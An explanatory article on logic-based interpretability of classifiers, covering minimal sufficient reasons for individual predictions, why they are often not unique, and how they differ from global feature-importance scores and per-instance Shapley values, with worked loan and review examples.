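# Minimal sufficient reasons for individual predictions, how they differ from global feature importance, and whether they are unique

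## What a minimal sufficient reason is

A minimal sufficient reason explains a single output of a classifier. It is a set of input features whose values in that case guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal because removing any one feature from it would break the guarantee. "Your credit score of 750 was enough by itself" is an explanation of this kind. The idea belongs to machine-learning interpretability, the study of how people can understand what trained models do, and more narrowly to its logic-based branch, where researchers want explanations they can prove correct.

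A classifier here is a function that takes a list of values and returns one of a finite number of classes, such as "accept" or "reject". Each position in the list is a feature (age, credit score), and an instance is one complete list, for example the values for one applicant. The function can be a neural network, a decision tree or a hand-written rule.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) distinguishes two explanation problems. The local problem is to explain why a classifier assigned a particular class to a particular instance. The global problem is to explain what leads to that class anywhere in the input space. Minimal sufficient reasons address the local problem. Global feature importance gives each feature one score for the model's behaviour over a whole population, rather than for a particular individual.

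### The sufficiency condition

Write f for the classifier, x for the instance and S for a set of features. S is sufficient for x when

$$f(x_S,\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for all allowed } z,$$

where the input on the left takes its values from x on the features in S and from z on all the others. In words: freeze the features in S, let the rest vary as they like, and the output never moves.

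In the simplest setting, every combination of values is allowed. The formula in the survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) includes an explicit set of inputs over which the condition must hold, and that set can be narrower. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) gives the example of a constraint that rules out any input describing a pregnant male. With such constraints, it is safer to phrase the condition as "every allowed input that agrees with x on S gets the output f(x)", because a mixture of x and z may fall outside the allowed set.

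Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because freezing more features leaves fewer inputs for which the prediction must hold. Marques-Silva uses this property to simplify the test for minimality. A sufficient set is minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient, and a set of 20 features has over a million proper subsets. But if all 20 subsets that lack just one feature are insufficient, every smaller subset is too, so 20 checks are enough.

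For inputs of fixed length, at least one minimal reason always exists. The set of all features is trivially sufficient, because the only input that agrees with x everywhere is x. Drop features from it until no more can go, and what remains is a minimal reason. (For a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, what remains is the empty set.)

For graphs and texts, even the whole input may not be a sufficient reason for its prediction. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) consider explanations that select part of an input and must hold for every input containing that part. The review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative, so even the full text of the first review does not guarantee a positive label. In MUTAG, a standard collection of molecules, they found that 14% of the instances are contained in an instance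 with a different label, so no part of those instances can be a sufficient explanation. This problem does not arise in a table with a fixed set of columns, because one complete row can never be part of another.

A minimal reason also differs from a trace of the model's computation, because it can omit features the model tested. Marques-Silva describes a small decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions in which one instance goes through five tests, each on a different square. When two of those squares keep their actual values, all eight combinations of values for the other three lead to the same class, and this pair is the instance's only minimal reason.

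### A loan decision, checked by hand

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, use a toy lending rule that is small enough to check completely. The rule accepts an applicant if at least one of these conditions holds:

- age is over 20 and the purpose of the loan is education
- the credit score is over 700
- the bank balance is over 50,000

The applicant is 30 years old, wants the loan for education, has a credit score of 750 and has 60,000 in the bank. The rule accepts the applicant. Assume every combination of values is allowed.

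We can test whether a set of features is sufficient by fixing them at the applicant's values and making all the others as unfavorable as possible. Age 19, a car loan, a score of 500 and an empty account work as the unfavorable values because none of them helps to meet any condition. If the rule still accepts the applicant, it will accept whatever values the other features take.

| Frozen features | Age | Purpose | Credit | Balance | Output |
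|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19 | car | 500 | 0 | reject |
| age | 30 | car | 500 | 0 | reject |
| purpose | 19 | education | 500 | 0 | reject |
| age, purpose | 30 | education | 500 | 0 | accept |
| credit | 19 | car | 750 | 0 | accept |
| balance | 19 | car | 500 | 60,000 | accept |

So {age, purpose} is sufficient, and the second and third rows show that removing either feature makes it insufficient. {credit} and {balance} are each sufficient too, and they are minimal because the empty set is not sufficient. The table omits ten of the 16 subsets of the four features. Each of the ten contains credit or balance plus at least one other feature, so it is sufficient but not minimal. The applicant therefore has exactly three minimal sufficient reasons, which are {age, purpose}, {credit} and {balance}.

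All three are correct explanations of the same decision, and {age, purpose} shares no features with the other two. Choosing the shortest explanation rules out {age, purpose} but leaves {credit} and {balance}, which have one feature each. The definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Where the names come from

The idea behind minimal sufficient reasons is older than machine learning. In Boolean logic, an implicant of a formula is a combination of variable settings that makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take. A prime implicant is an implicant from which no setting can be removed without losing this guarantee. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives the example of a college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a previous application, a high grade average, or work experience. "Passed the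 exam, applied before, high grades" is an implicant of this rule but not a prime one, because "passed the exam, applied before" is already enough for admission. Darwiche and Hirth note that artificial intelligence researchers had earlier used prime implicants to diagnose faulty devices. In diagnosis, the counterpart of the explanation is a minimal statement about which components work and which do not.

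Two research groups independently applied the idea to trained classifiers. One group, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, converted probabilistic classifiers into decision diagrams that give the same output on every input, then found the prime implicants that match the instance. They called these PI-explanations. The notion is local because of this matching. A rule may have many prime implicants, but only those that agree with the applicant's values can explain the applicant's result.

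*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) approaches the idea through abduction, which looks for hypotheses from which an observation would follow. The classifier, written as a set of constraints, is the background theory. The instance's feature values are the available hypotheses, and the prediction is the observation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of hypotheses that entails the prediction. This works for any model that can be written as constraints for an automated solver, including neural networks. Explanations are not unique even in the paper's first worked example, where a model takes two integer inputs and outputs 1 unless both are zero or negative. When the inputs are 3 and 2, either one alone guarantees the output, so the instance has two one-feature explanations.

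Darwiche and Hirth then renamed the PI-explanation a "sufficient reason". All three names are still in use, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists them as synonyms.

### Two meanings of "minimal"

The word "minimal" is also ambiguous. It can mean that no feature can be dropped without losing sufficiency, or that no other sufficient set has fewer features. The second property implies the first, because a sufficient set with the fewest features has no smaller sufficient subset. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that the converse is false with a small example, the function "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃" with all three inputs equal to 1. Both {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are sufficient, and neither feature can be dropped from {x₂, x₃}, but it is twice the size of {x₁}. Likewise, neither feature can be dropped from the loan applicant's {age, purpose}, although a smaller sufficient set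 exists.

From here on, "minimal reason" means that no feature can be dropped and "smallest reason" means that no sufficient set for the instance has fewer features. Authors in the field follow no such convention:

- In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), a "sufficient reason" is already a set with nothing to spare, and a "minimal sufficient reason" is one with the fewest features.
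- In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), a "sufficient reason" need not be trimmed at all. The "minimal" one has nothing to spare, and the one with the fewest features is the "minimum".
- Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call the one with the fewest features the "shortest".
- Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *ExplAIner*, distinguish weak abductive explanations (sufficient, perhaps with spare features), abductive explanations (nothing to spare) and minimum abductive explanations (fewest features).

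The phrase "minimal sufficient reason" means one thing in a 2021 paper on decision trees and another in a 2022 paper on decision trees. Usage can also be inconsistent within a single paper. Shih and colleagues' formal definition of a PI-explanation requires only that nothing can be dropped, and they note that two explanations of one decision can differ in length, but their introduction and conclusion describe it as the "smallest" set of features. To find out what a program returns, a reader can check the formal definition or look for the terms "subset-minimal" (nothing can be dropped) and "cardinality-minimal" (fewest features), which are the least ambiguous labels.

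Shih and colleagues also introduced the "minimum-cardinality explanation", which sounds like a smallest reason but is defined differently. It applies to yes/no features. For a positive decision, it is a complete instance that still gets a yes with as few "yes" features as possible, all of which are also "yes" in the original instance. A smallest reason instead minimises the number of frozen features, whether they are "yes" or "no". Shih and colleagues proved that the two match when the classifier is monotone, meaning that changing a feature from no to yes can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. For other classifiers they can differ.

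### Necessary, relevant and irrelevant features

When an instance has several minimal reasons, a feature is necessary if it is in all of them, relevant if it is in at least one, and irrelevant if it is in none. The loan applicant has no necessary features, since no feature is in all three reasons. All four features are relevant because each is in at least one.

The labels can change from one applicant to the next. The same rule accepts an applicant who is also 30 and also wants to study, but has a credit score of 650 and 10,000 in the bank. For this applicant, {age, purpose} is the only minimal reason, so age and purpose are necessary and credit and balance are irrelevant. The rule rejects a 19-year-old who wants a car loan and has a credit score of 600 and the same 10,000. To guarantee a rejection, a reason must block all three routes to acceptance. Either age or purpose is enough to block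 the first, so the minimal reasons are {age, credit, balance} and {purpose, credit, balance}. Here credit and balance are necessary, while age and purpose are relevant but not necessary.

An easier way to test whether a feature is necessary is to check whether changing it alone can change the output. If a feature is in every minimal reason, the other features together cannot be sufficient, because trimming that set would produce a minimal reason without the feature. So some change to this feature alone must change the output. Conversely, if changing a feature alone can change the output, no set without it is sufficient, so it is in every minimal reason. The rejected 19-year-old could get the loan by raising the credit score alone or the balance alone, but not by changing age alone.

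For yes/no features, this means that flipping a necessary feature by itself always flips the decision, as Darwiche and Hirth prove. Flipping several necessary features at once may not flip it. Their example is a classifier that returns yes when X, Y and Z all hold, or when Z holds and X and Y both fail. For an instance with all three, the only minimal reason is {X, Y, Z}, so every feature is necessary. Flipping X or Y alone changes the decision to no, but flipping both leaves it at yes, for a different reason.

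One sufficiency check is thus enough to determine whether a feature is necessary. There is generally no such shortcut for relevance, because the feature might appear in a minimal reason that nobody has found yet. Most of the complexity results in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) concern relevance.

A feature can also be irrelevant to an instance even though the rule uses it. Liu and Lorini describe Alice, who is employed, is not male and rents a flat in the city centre. Their lender accepts people who are employed and who are also either male or property owners, so it rejects Alice. The only minimal reason for the rejection is {gender, ownership}. Although nobody gets a loan without a job, employment is irrelevant here because having a job cannot contribute to a rejection. Gender alone is a contrastive set, which is a set of features whose values one can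 change, while keeping the others fixed, so that the output changes. A man with otherwise the same data would get the loan.

### What a reader can infer about the omitted features

Suppose the bank gives the first applicant one minimal reason, {age, purpose}. The applicant then knows that every 30-year-old who wants an education loan is accepted, whatever their credit score and balance, even if nobody has ever seen that combination of values. *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity in Tech* (2026) states the same guarantee in terms of people, which is that anyone who shares the listed values receives the same prediction.

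Credit score and balance mattered here even though {age, purpose} omits them, since either one alone would have secured the loan. As Biradar and colleagues point out, a person who sees only {age, purpose} cannot tell whether the missing features mattered, or whether credit score mattered more than age. They say the applicant can still infer that age and purpose "played a big role", but even that seems too strong, because with a score of 750 the applicant would have got the loan at any age and for any purpose.

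The features that a minimal sufficient reason omits are irrelevant only given the features it lists. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of Lara, a patient who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A, and whom a classifier flags for a disease. Diabetes and weight form one minimal reason, and diabetes and blood type form the other. Blood type is irrelevant given the first pair and weight is irrelevant given the second, but both can't be ignored together, because a diabetic who is underweight and has blood type O gets the opposite answer.

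A minimal reason also doesn't show what would change the outcome. If any feature is dropped from the reason, the remaining features no longer guarantee the output, but changing that feature's value might not change the output. If the loan applicant's credit score fell to 500, the reason {credit} would no longer apply, but the loan would still be approved because of the applicant's balance.

A smaller limitation is that the reason gives only the instance's exact values for the features it lists. {credit} guarantees acceptance for people with a score of 750 but, strictly speaking, not for people with a score of 760, although the rule only requires a score above 700. Darwiche describes a more general kind of reason that can include a range of values. In Lara's case, it replaces "blood type A" with "blood type A or B".

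When a prediction has only one minimal sufficient reason, the features in it are exactly the necessary ones, and every omitted feature is irrelevant to the prediction. Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for this case. Under their example college's admission rule, Susan, a first-time applicant with no work experience, got in because she passed the exam and has high grades. Greg also passed the exam, and he has both applied before and worked. Either of those, together with the exam, would have been enough to admit him, so no single set of his features can follow "because".

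## How minimal reasons differ from global feature importance

A minimal reason explains one applicant's result, so it can't show how much a bank's model relies on credit scores in general. The bank may want to know that, perhaps because it pays for the credit scores. The usual tool is a global importance measure, and the common ones differ in what they measure.

### Three ways to score a feature

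Permutation importance dates from work on random forests in 2001. To compute it, shuffle one column of the data so that each row gets some other row's value, then see how much worse the model predicts. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as a ratio:

$$\text{MR}_j(f)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f(X'_j,\,X_{-j}),\,Y\big)}{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f(X),\,Y\big)}$$

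Here Y is the true outcome, L is a loss (a penalty for wrong predictions), X′ⱼ is a value of feature j from an unrelated row, and X₋ⱼ stands for the other features. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature. The ratio can fall below 1, for example if the model treats a bad sign as a good one. Taking the difference instead of the ratio gives the increase in loss and also works for a model that makes no errors.

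The mean absolute Shapley score starts from individual predictions. A Shapley score φⱼ(x) is feature j's average contribution to the prediction for x, over all orders in which the features could be revealed. The global score is the average size of these contributions over m instances:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\varphi_j(x^{(i)})\big|$$

*φ-Table* (2025) ranks features by this score and keeps the top k, which is a common way to use it. The score has no sign, so a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others can still rank high. The formula also doesn't include the true outcomes, so the score measures how far a feature moves the output, whether or not this makes the predictions more accurate.

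SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, applies the Shapley formula to accuracy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, first define the predictive power of a set of features S:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\varnothing,\,Y\big)-\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_S(X_S),\,Y\big)$$

In this formula ℓ is again a loss, f_S(X_S) is the model's average output given only the features in S, and f_∅ is its average output given nothing. So v(S) is the amount by which the features in S reduce the loss. A feature's SAGE score is its average contribution to v, where d is the number of features:

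$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\not\ni j}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

The scores add up to the predictive power of all the features together.

Covert and colleagues designed SAGE to score features that overlap or work together. Suppose two features are perfectly correlated and both predict the outcome well. Retraining the model without one of them hardly changes its accuracy, because the other carries the same information, so both look unimportant by that test. SAGE instead gives them equal credit.

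As a side effect, a feature the model never uses can score above zero because it is correlated with one the model does use. Covert and colleagues say this may sometimes be desirable. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats it as a flaw, and adds that most features get non-zero scores, which makes the list of "important" ones unmanageable. Part of the disagreement is about how to fill in missing features. The definition of SAGE draws them from the rows that match the known values, but the practical algorithm draws them independently, which brings the scores closer to what the model itself computes.

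Each score has a different use. Permutation importance helps decide which variables need precise measurement, since it shows how much accuracy the model would lose if a variable's values turned into noise. The mean absolute Shapley score shows which features typically move the output most. SAGE shows how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy, and Covert and colleagues use it to find corrupted features when a model performs unexpectedly badly. All three scores are averages over a population, so they can give very little information about a particular person.

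### A feature that ranks last but decides a case

Suppose the earlier function, "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃", is a lending rule. The lender accepts anyone with a state guarantee (x₁), and anyone with both a steady income (x₂) and a clean credit record (x₃). One applicant in 100 has the guarantee, half have a steady income, and half have a clean record. The three features are independent.

Suppose we redraw one feature at random and leave the others alone. Redrawing x₁ can change the output only if the applicant does not have both x₂ and x₃, which has probability 0.75. The new value must also differ from the old one, which has probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. So redrawing x₁ changes the output with probability 0.75 × 0.0198 = 0.01485. Redrawing x₂ can change the output only if x₁ is 0 and x₃ is 1, which has probability 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. The new value differs from the old one half the time,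 so redrawing x₂ changes the output with probability 0.2475. The probability is the same for x₃ by symmetry.

If the true outcomes follow the rule exactly, these probabilities also equal the permutation scores, measured as the increase in the error rate. The mean absolute Shapley scores are the same numbers too, as they are for any monotone rule with independent yes/no features. SAGE with squared error gives different numbers here but the same ranking.

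| Feature | Redraw changes output | Mean absolute Shapley score | SAGE score | Instances for which the feature is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.01485 | 0.01485 | 0.0064 | 75% |
| x₂ | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0.0924 | 49.5% |
| x₃ | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0.0924 | 49.5% |

So x₁ comes last by a wide margin on all three scores. Suppose an applicant has the guarantee, no steady income and a poor record (1,0,0). The guarantee alone forces acceptance. Without it, the other two values lead to rejection, so every sufficient set must include it. The only minimal reason is therefore {x₁}, even though x₁ has the lowest scores.

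More surprisingly, the last column of the table shows that the guarantee, x₁, is necessary for more people than x₂. Three quarters of applicants would get a different decision if their guarantee status flipped, and most of them are rejected applicants who would have been approved with a guarantee. The redraw score for x₁ is low because almost everyone has the same value, so a redraw rarely changes it. For independent yes/no features, the redraw score is the probability that the feature is necessary multiplied by the probability that a redraw changes its value.

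The low score comes from averaging over a population in which 99% of people lack the guarantee, not from Shapley scores as such. For the instance (1,0,0) alone, x₁ has a Shapley score of 0.9075, far larger in magnitude than the scores of the other two features.

The minimal reason is more useful to the applicant who wants to know what secured the loan, or to a caseworker who has to justify that decision. The global scores would point them to income and credit record, neither of which was in this applicant's favour. A developer deciding which columns to collect or clean first needs the global scores instead, because they show that bad income data would hurt accuracy more than bad guarantee data. Working that out from thousands of individual reasons would be clumsy.

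Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary model that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. That is useful to a court system deciding whether to buy the software, but it doesn't show whether race affected a particular defendant's score. Fisher and colleagues worked without access to COMPAS itself, by examining the whole range of models that predict its scores about equally well. But proving that a set of features is sufficient requires the actual model or an exact description of it.

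### Is it safe to drop a low-scoring feature?

People often delete the features with the lowest global importance scores. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a model can depend on a feature even when that feature's mean absolute Shapley score is exactly zero. The paper gives an example of a function of two features with data lying on a ring. Feature 1 has a Shapley score of zero at every point of the ring, but the function still varies with feature 1 there.

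The trick works because the usual version of SHAP (the common software for Shapley scores) mixes values from different rows. Many of these mixtures fall outside the ring, where there is no data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues were free to choose the function's values at those points, and they chose values that make the contributions cancel on the ring.

Their remedy is to shuffle every column independently before computing the scores, so that the average also covers the mixtures. If a feature's Shapley score is zero at every point of this extended data, the function does not depend on the feature there, and the converse holds too. They also prove a version for small scores. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are d features, and the mean absolute score on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function g that ignores the feature satisfies

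$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big]< d^2\varepsilon,$$

where the average is over the shuffled distribution. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, with an extra term for sampling error.

The bound is loose when there are many features. A function that always returns ½ is within 0.25 of f in mean squared error, so with 20 features the theorem's bound improves on this only if ε is below 0.000625. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted to find out when the existing practice of using SHAP to remove features is sound, and they don't recommend it as a first choice.

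Even a tight bound of this kind applies only to an average. In the lending example, the features are independent, so shuffling changes nothing. If the lender drops x₁ and uses the rule "x₂ and x₃", only 0.75% of decisions change. Those 0.75% are exactly the applicants who were accepted solely because of their guarantee, and all of them are now rejected.

High scores can mislead as well as low ones, because a predictor may not need a high-scoring feature. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, give an example in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome, with random noise added at each step. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add nothing, so a predictor needs only X₃. The Shapley scores are still 2/6 for X₁, 5/6 for X₂ and 11/6 for X₃. X₁ and X₂ get nonzero scores because of the orderings in which they come before X₃.

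Zheng and Raskutti therefore replace the average contribution with the smallest one. In the chain this gives the correct values of 0, 0 and 1. The method relies on what they call null monotonicity, the assumption that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. This assumption fails if, for example, the outcome is whether two fair coin tosses differ. Neither toss alone helps predict the outcome, so both get a minimum of zero, although together they determine it. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming that the data contain no coincidental cancellations. Exact duplicates are also a problem, because each copy adds nothing once the other is known, but deleting both would lose the information.

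*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that using a global Shapley score to select features is a separate modelling decision. It cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley axioms don't lead to a suitable subset of features.

Other recent work deals with statistical noise in these procedures. Software usually estimates Shapley scores by sampling, so two features can swap ranks by chance. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) provides tests for whether the top ranks are stable and algorithms that find the top K features with a chosen probability. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) develops tests for the effects of selected features that account for using the same data to select them. These methods make rankings more trustworthy, but in the lending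 example the rank of x₁ is already perfectly stable, and dropping x₁ would still be wrong for some applicants.

### A sufficient set for every instance at once

To drop features without changing anyone's decision, one needs a guarantee that covers every instance. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define a set of features S as globally sufficient when

$$f(x_S,\,z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } z.$$

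This is the earlier sufficiency condition, except that it must now hold for every x, not just one. The output therefore depends only on the features in S, and removing the others from the application form would not change any decision.

One instance can have many minimal reasons, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of features. But if every combination of feature values is allowed, a classifier has exactly one minimal global sufficient set.

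Suppose A and B are both globally sufficient, and let x and y be any two inputs that agree on the features A and B share. Let w be an input that matches x on A and y on B, with any values for the remaining features. Such an input exists because x and y agree wherever A and B overlap. Since A and B are both sufficient, f(w) = f(x) and f(w) = f(y), so f(x) = f(y).

Any two inputs that agree on the overlap of A and B therefore get the same output, so the overlap is also globally sufficient. A minimal set contains no smaller sufficient set, so if A and B are both minimal, the overlap must equal each of them, and A = B.

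Therefore, "minimal" and "smallest" mean the same thing for global sets, and ties cannot occur. The argument fails for a single instance because a set that is sufficient for that instance may not be sufficient for y. For the instance (1,1,1) in the lending example, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are both sufficient but share no features. The set {x₂, x₃} guarantees acceptance when both values are 1, but it guarantees no outcome for a y with other values.

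#### Two features that are always equal

The proof also requires w to be an allowed input, but w may not be one. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are yes/no features that always have the same value, perhaps because a database stores the same fact twice. The only allowed inputs are (0,0) and (1,1). Let the classifier return x₁.

Knowing either x₁ or x₂ settles the output, so {x₁} and {x₂} are both globally sufficient. The empty set is not, because the two allowed inputs, (0,0) and (1,1), get different outputs. Both sets are therefore minimal, and they have no features in common. Repeating the proof with x = (0,0) and y = (1,1) would require w = (0,1), which is not an allowed input.

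Bassan and colleagues note that their uniqueness proof works for both discrete and continuous features. This holds if the features can vary independently. Real tables often contain near-duplicate features, such as age and year of birth, and uniqueness can fail if only realistic inputs count.

#### Which features belong to the set

Bassan and colleagues prove that when every combination of feature values is allowed, the minimal global set contains exactly the features that are necessary for at least one instance. Every other feature is irrelevant to every instance.

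One direction is immediate. If changing a feature alone changes the output for some instance, no globally sufficient set can omit that feature. For the other direction, collect all the features that are necessary for some instance, and take two inputs x and y that agree on all of them. Turn x into y by changing the remaining features one at a time. None of these features can ever change the output by itself, so the output stays the same at every step, and f(x) = f(y). The collected features are therefore globally sufficient. (This argument needs all the intermediate inputs to be allowed. With the two always-equal features, neither can change alone, so neither is necessary for any instance, yet the output still depends on them.)

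Under the earlier loan rule, the first applicant had no necessary features, but each of the four features was necessary for one of the other two applicants. The minimal global set therefore contains all four. For the rule with the guarantee, the minimal global set contains all three features, including x₁, which has a score of 0.01485.

An auditor can use the minimal global set to check for discrimination. If a protected feature such as gender is outside the set, changing it never changes any decision, which a low importance score can't establish. But the check covers only the feature itself, and a model could still discriminate through a proxy such as a postcode.

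Because the guarantee is so strict, the set tends to be large. It has to include a feature even if that feature matters to only one instance in a million. *Unifying Formal Explanations* observes that global sufficient sets often include nearly all the features, and studies a relaxed version in which the output only has to stay the same with a given average probability.

Bassan and colleagues also link global sets to contrastive sets. A globally sufficient set must share at least one feature with every contrastive set of every instance, since otherwise the output could change while the features in the sufficient set stayed fixed. Their example is slightly misleading. It supposes that the contrastive sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and gives {2, 4} as the smallest set that shares a feature with all three. But {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} also do, which would contradict the uniqueness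 of the smallest globally sufficient set. Those three sets can't be the complete list for any classifier that accepts every combination of values. If changing several features together changes the output, then changing them one at a time must change it at some step, so for some instance a single feature is a contrastive set.

### When the global set is easier to find

One might expect a guarantee about all instances to be harder to compute than a guarantee about one. Bassan and colleagues show that this depends on the model. They compare the difficulty of deciding whether a sufficient set of at most a given size exists:

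| Model | For one instance | For all instances |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Linear classifiers | polynomial time | coNP-complete |

Polynomial time means the amount of computation grows at a manageable rate with the size of the model. All known methods for NP-complete and coNP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and would remain hard even with an instant solver for NP-complete ones. The results are for yes/no features, but many extend to continuous ones.

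For trees and neural networks, the smallest sufficient reason is easier to find globally than for a single instance, because there is only one minimal reason globally. For a single instance, removing features until no more can be removed may leave a minimal reason that isn't the smallest, and finding the smallest may require searching a huge number of candidates. Globally, removing features in any order leads to the same minimal set.

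In a decision tree, each sufficiency check is quick. A set S is globally sufficient if every two leaves with different classes require conflicting values for some feature in S, and a tree with 100 leaves has at most 4,950 pairs to compare. In a neural network, each check is coNP-complete, so the problem is still hard. But finding a minimal sufficient set takes only one check per feature, and existing tools for verifying neural networks can attempt these checks.

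For linear classifiers, by contrast, it is easier to check whether a set of features S is sufficient for one instance than to check it globally. A linear classifier adds up weighted feature values and compares the total with a threshold. To check one instance, we fix the features in S, set all the others to their least favorable values, and see whether the total stays on the same side of the threshold. A global check must cover every combination of values for the features in S, which can require solving a hard arithmetic problem.

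The proof of hardness uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a target T. The proof makes the numbers the weights of yes/no features, adds one extra feature with weight ½, and sets the threshold at T + ¼. The extra feature can then change the output only if some of the other weights add up to exactly T. With weights 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 11, no combination works, so the extra feature never matters. With a target of 12, it matters when the features with weights 3 and 9 are on and the one with weight 5 is off. Deciding whether the extra feature can be dropped therefore requires solving the subset-sum problem. The difficulty comes from weights with many digits, because standard methods solve subset-sum quickly when the numbers are small.

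In a neural network with yes/no features, checking whether a feature is necessary for one instance takes only two runs of the network, one with the feature as it is and one with it flipped. But deciding whether a feature is necessary for every instance is coNP-complete.

### Conditions that guarantee a class

*Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2026) uses the same term, "global sufficient reason", for a logical condition that guarantees one particular class. In its example, a bank approves every applicant who has stable employment and whose answers on "existing debt" and "good credit history" are the same. An applicant with stable employment therefore qualifies with either no debt and a poor history or debt and a good history. This condition includes values and a comparison between features, whereas the sets that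 Bassan and colleagues study contain only the names of features. Calautti and colleagues call that earlier notion "fundamentally different" from theirs.

Calautti and colleagues' conditions are closer to minimal reasons for individuals. The reason {x₁} for the instance (1,0,0) becomes "x₁ = 1 guarantees acceptance", which applies to anyone with x₁ = 1. Because each condition covers only some of the accepted inputs, they look for conditions that cover as much as possible. By this they mean either that a condition covers the largest number of inputs, or that it can't be widened without including inputs from another class.

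There can, however, be more than one condition that can't be widened. In the lending example, "x₁ = 1" is one and "x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1" is another. Neither includes the other, and widening either would admit an applicant whom the rule rejects.

The ranking of models by difficulty also changes. For linear classifiers, it is very easy to check whether a condition guarantees the class and whether it covers the largest possible number of inputs. For neural networks and binary decision diagrams (a more compact relative of decision trees), checking whether a condition guarantees the class is coNP-complete, and checking that it also can't be widened is even harder.

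Decision diagrams are hard here, although Bassan and colleagues found them easy, because these conditions can compare features with each other. If a condition only fixes values, as in "x₁ = 1", one can follow the remaining paths through the diagram and check whether any leads to the wrong class. A condition such as "x₃ = x₄" links choices at distant points of the diagram, and Calautti and colleagues use such links to encode hard logic problems.

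## How minimal reasons differ from Shapley scores for the same prediction

Shapley scores for a single prediction avoid the main weakness of global scores because they explain the same instance as a minimal reason does. The two can still differ on which features matter, even when both are computed exactly.

### What a Shapley score averages

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its players. To explain a prediction, one treats the features as the players and the output as the winnings. With n features, the score of feature i is

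$$\varphi_i(x)=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here v(S), the value function, is the model's output given only the features in S. Most models can't run with features missing, so computing v(S) requires a rule for handling the missing features. SHAP usually replaces them with values from other rows of data and averages the outputs. For text, one can delete the words outside S.

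The fraction in the formula is the probability that a random ordering of the features puts exactly those in S before i, so the score is an average over orderings. The scores add up to f(x) − v(∅).

### A film review with two explanations

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) uses a hand-written model that scores the sentiment of film reviews. The model returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good". Otherwise it returns 0.7 for "nice", 0.6 for "good" and 0 for anything else.

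The model gives the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" a score of 0.9. Only three of its words can affect the output, and they can be ordered in six ways. Each row below shows how much the output changes as each word appears.

| Order | very | good | nice |
|---|---|---|---|
| very, good, nice | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| good, very, nice | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
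| good, nice, very | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| nice, very, good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| nice, good, very | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **Average** | **0.117** | **0.417** | **0.367** |

The only minimal reason is {very, good}. With these two words, the output is 0.9 with or without "nice", and if either is missing, the output is at most 0.7. So the minimal reason includes "very" but not "nice", even though "nice" has three times the Shapley score.

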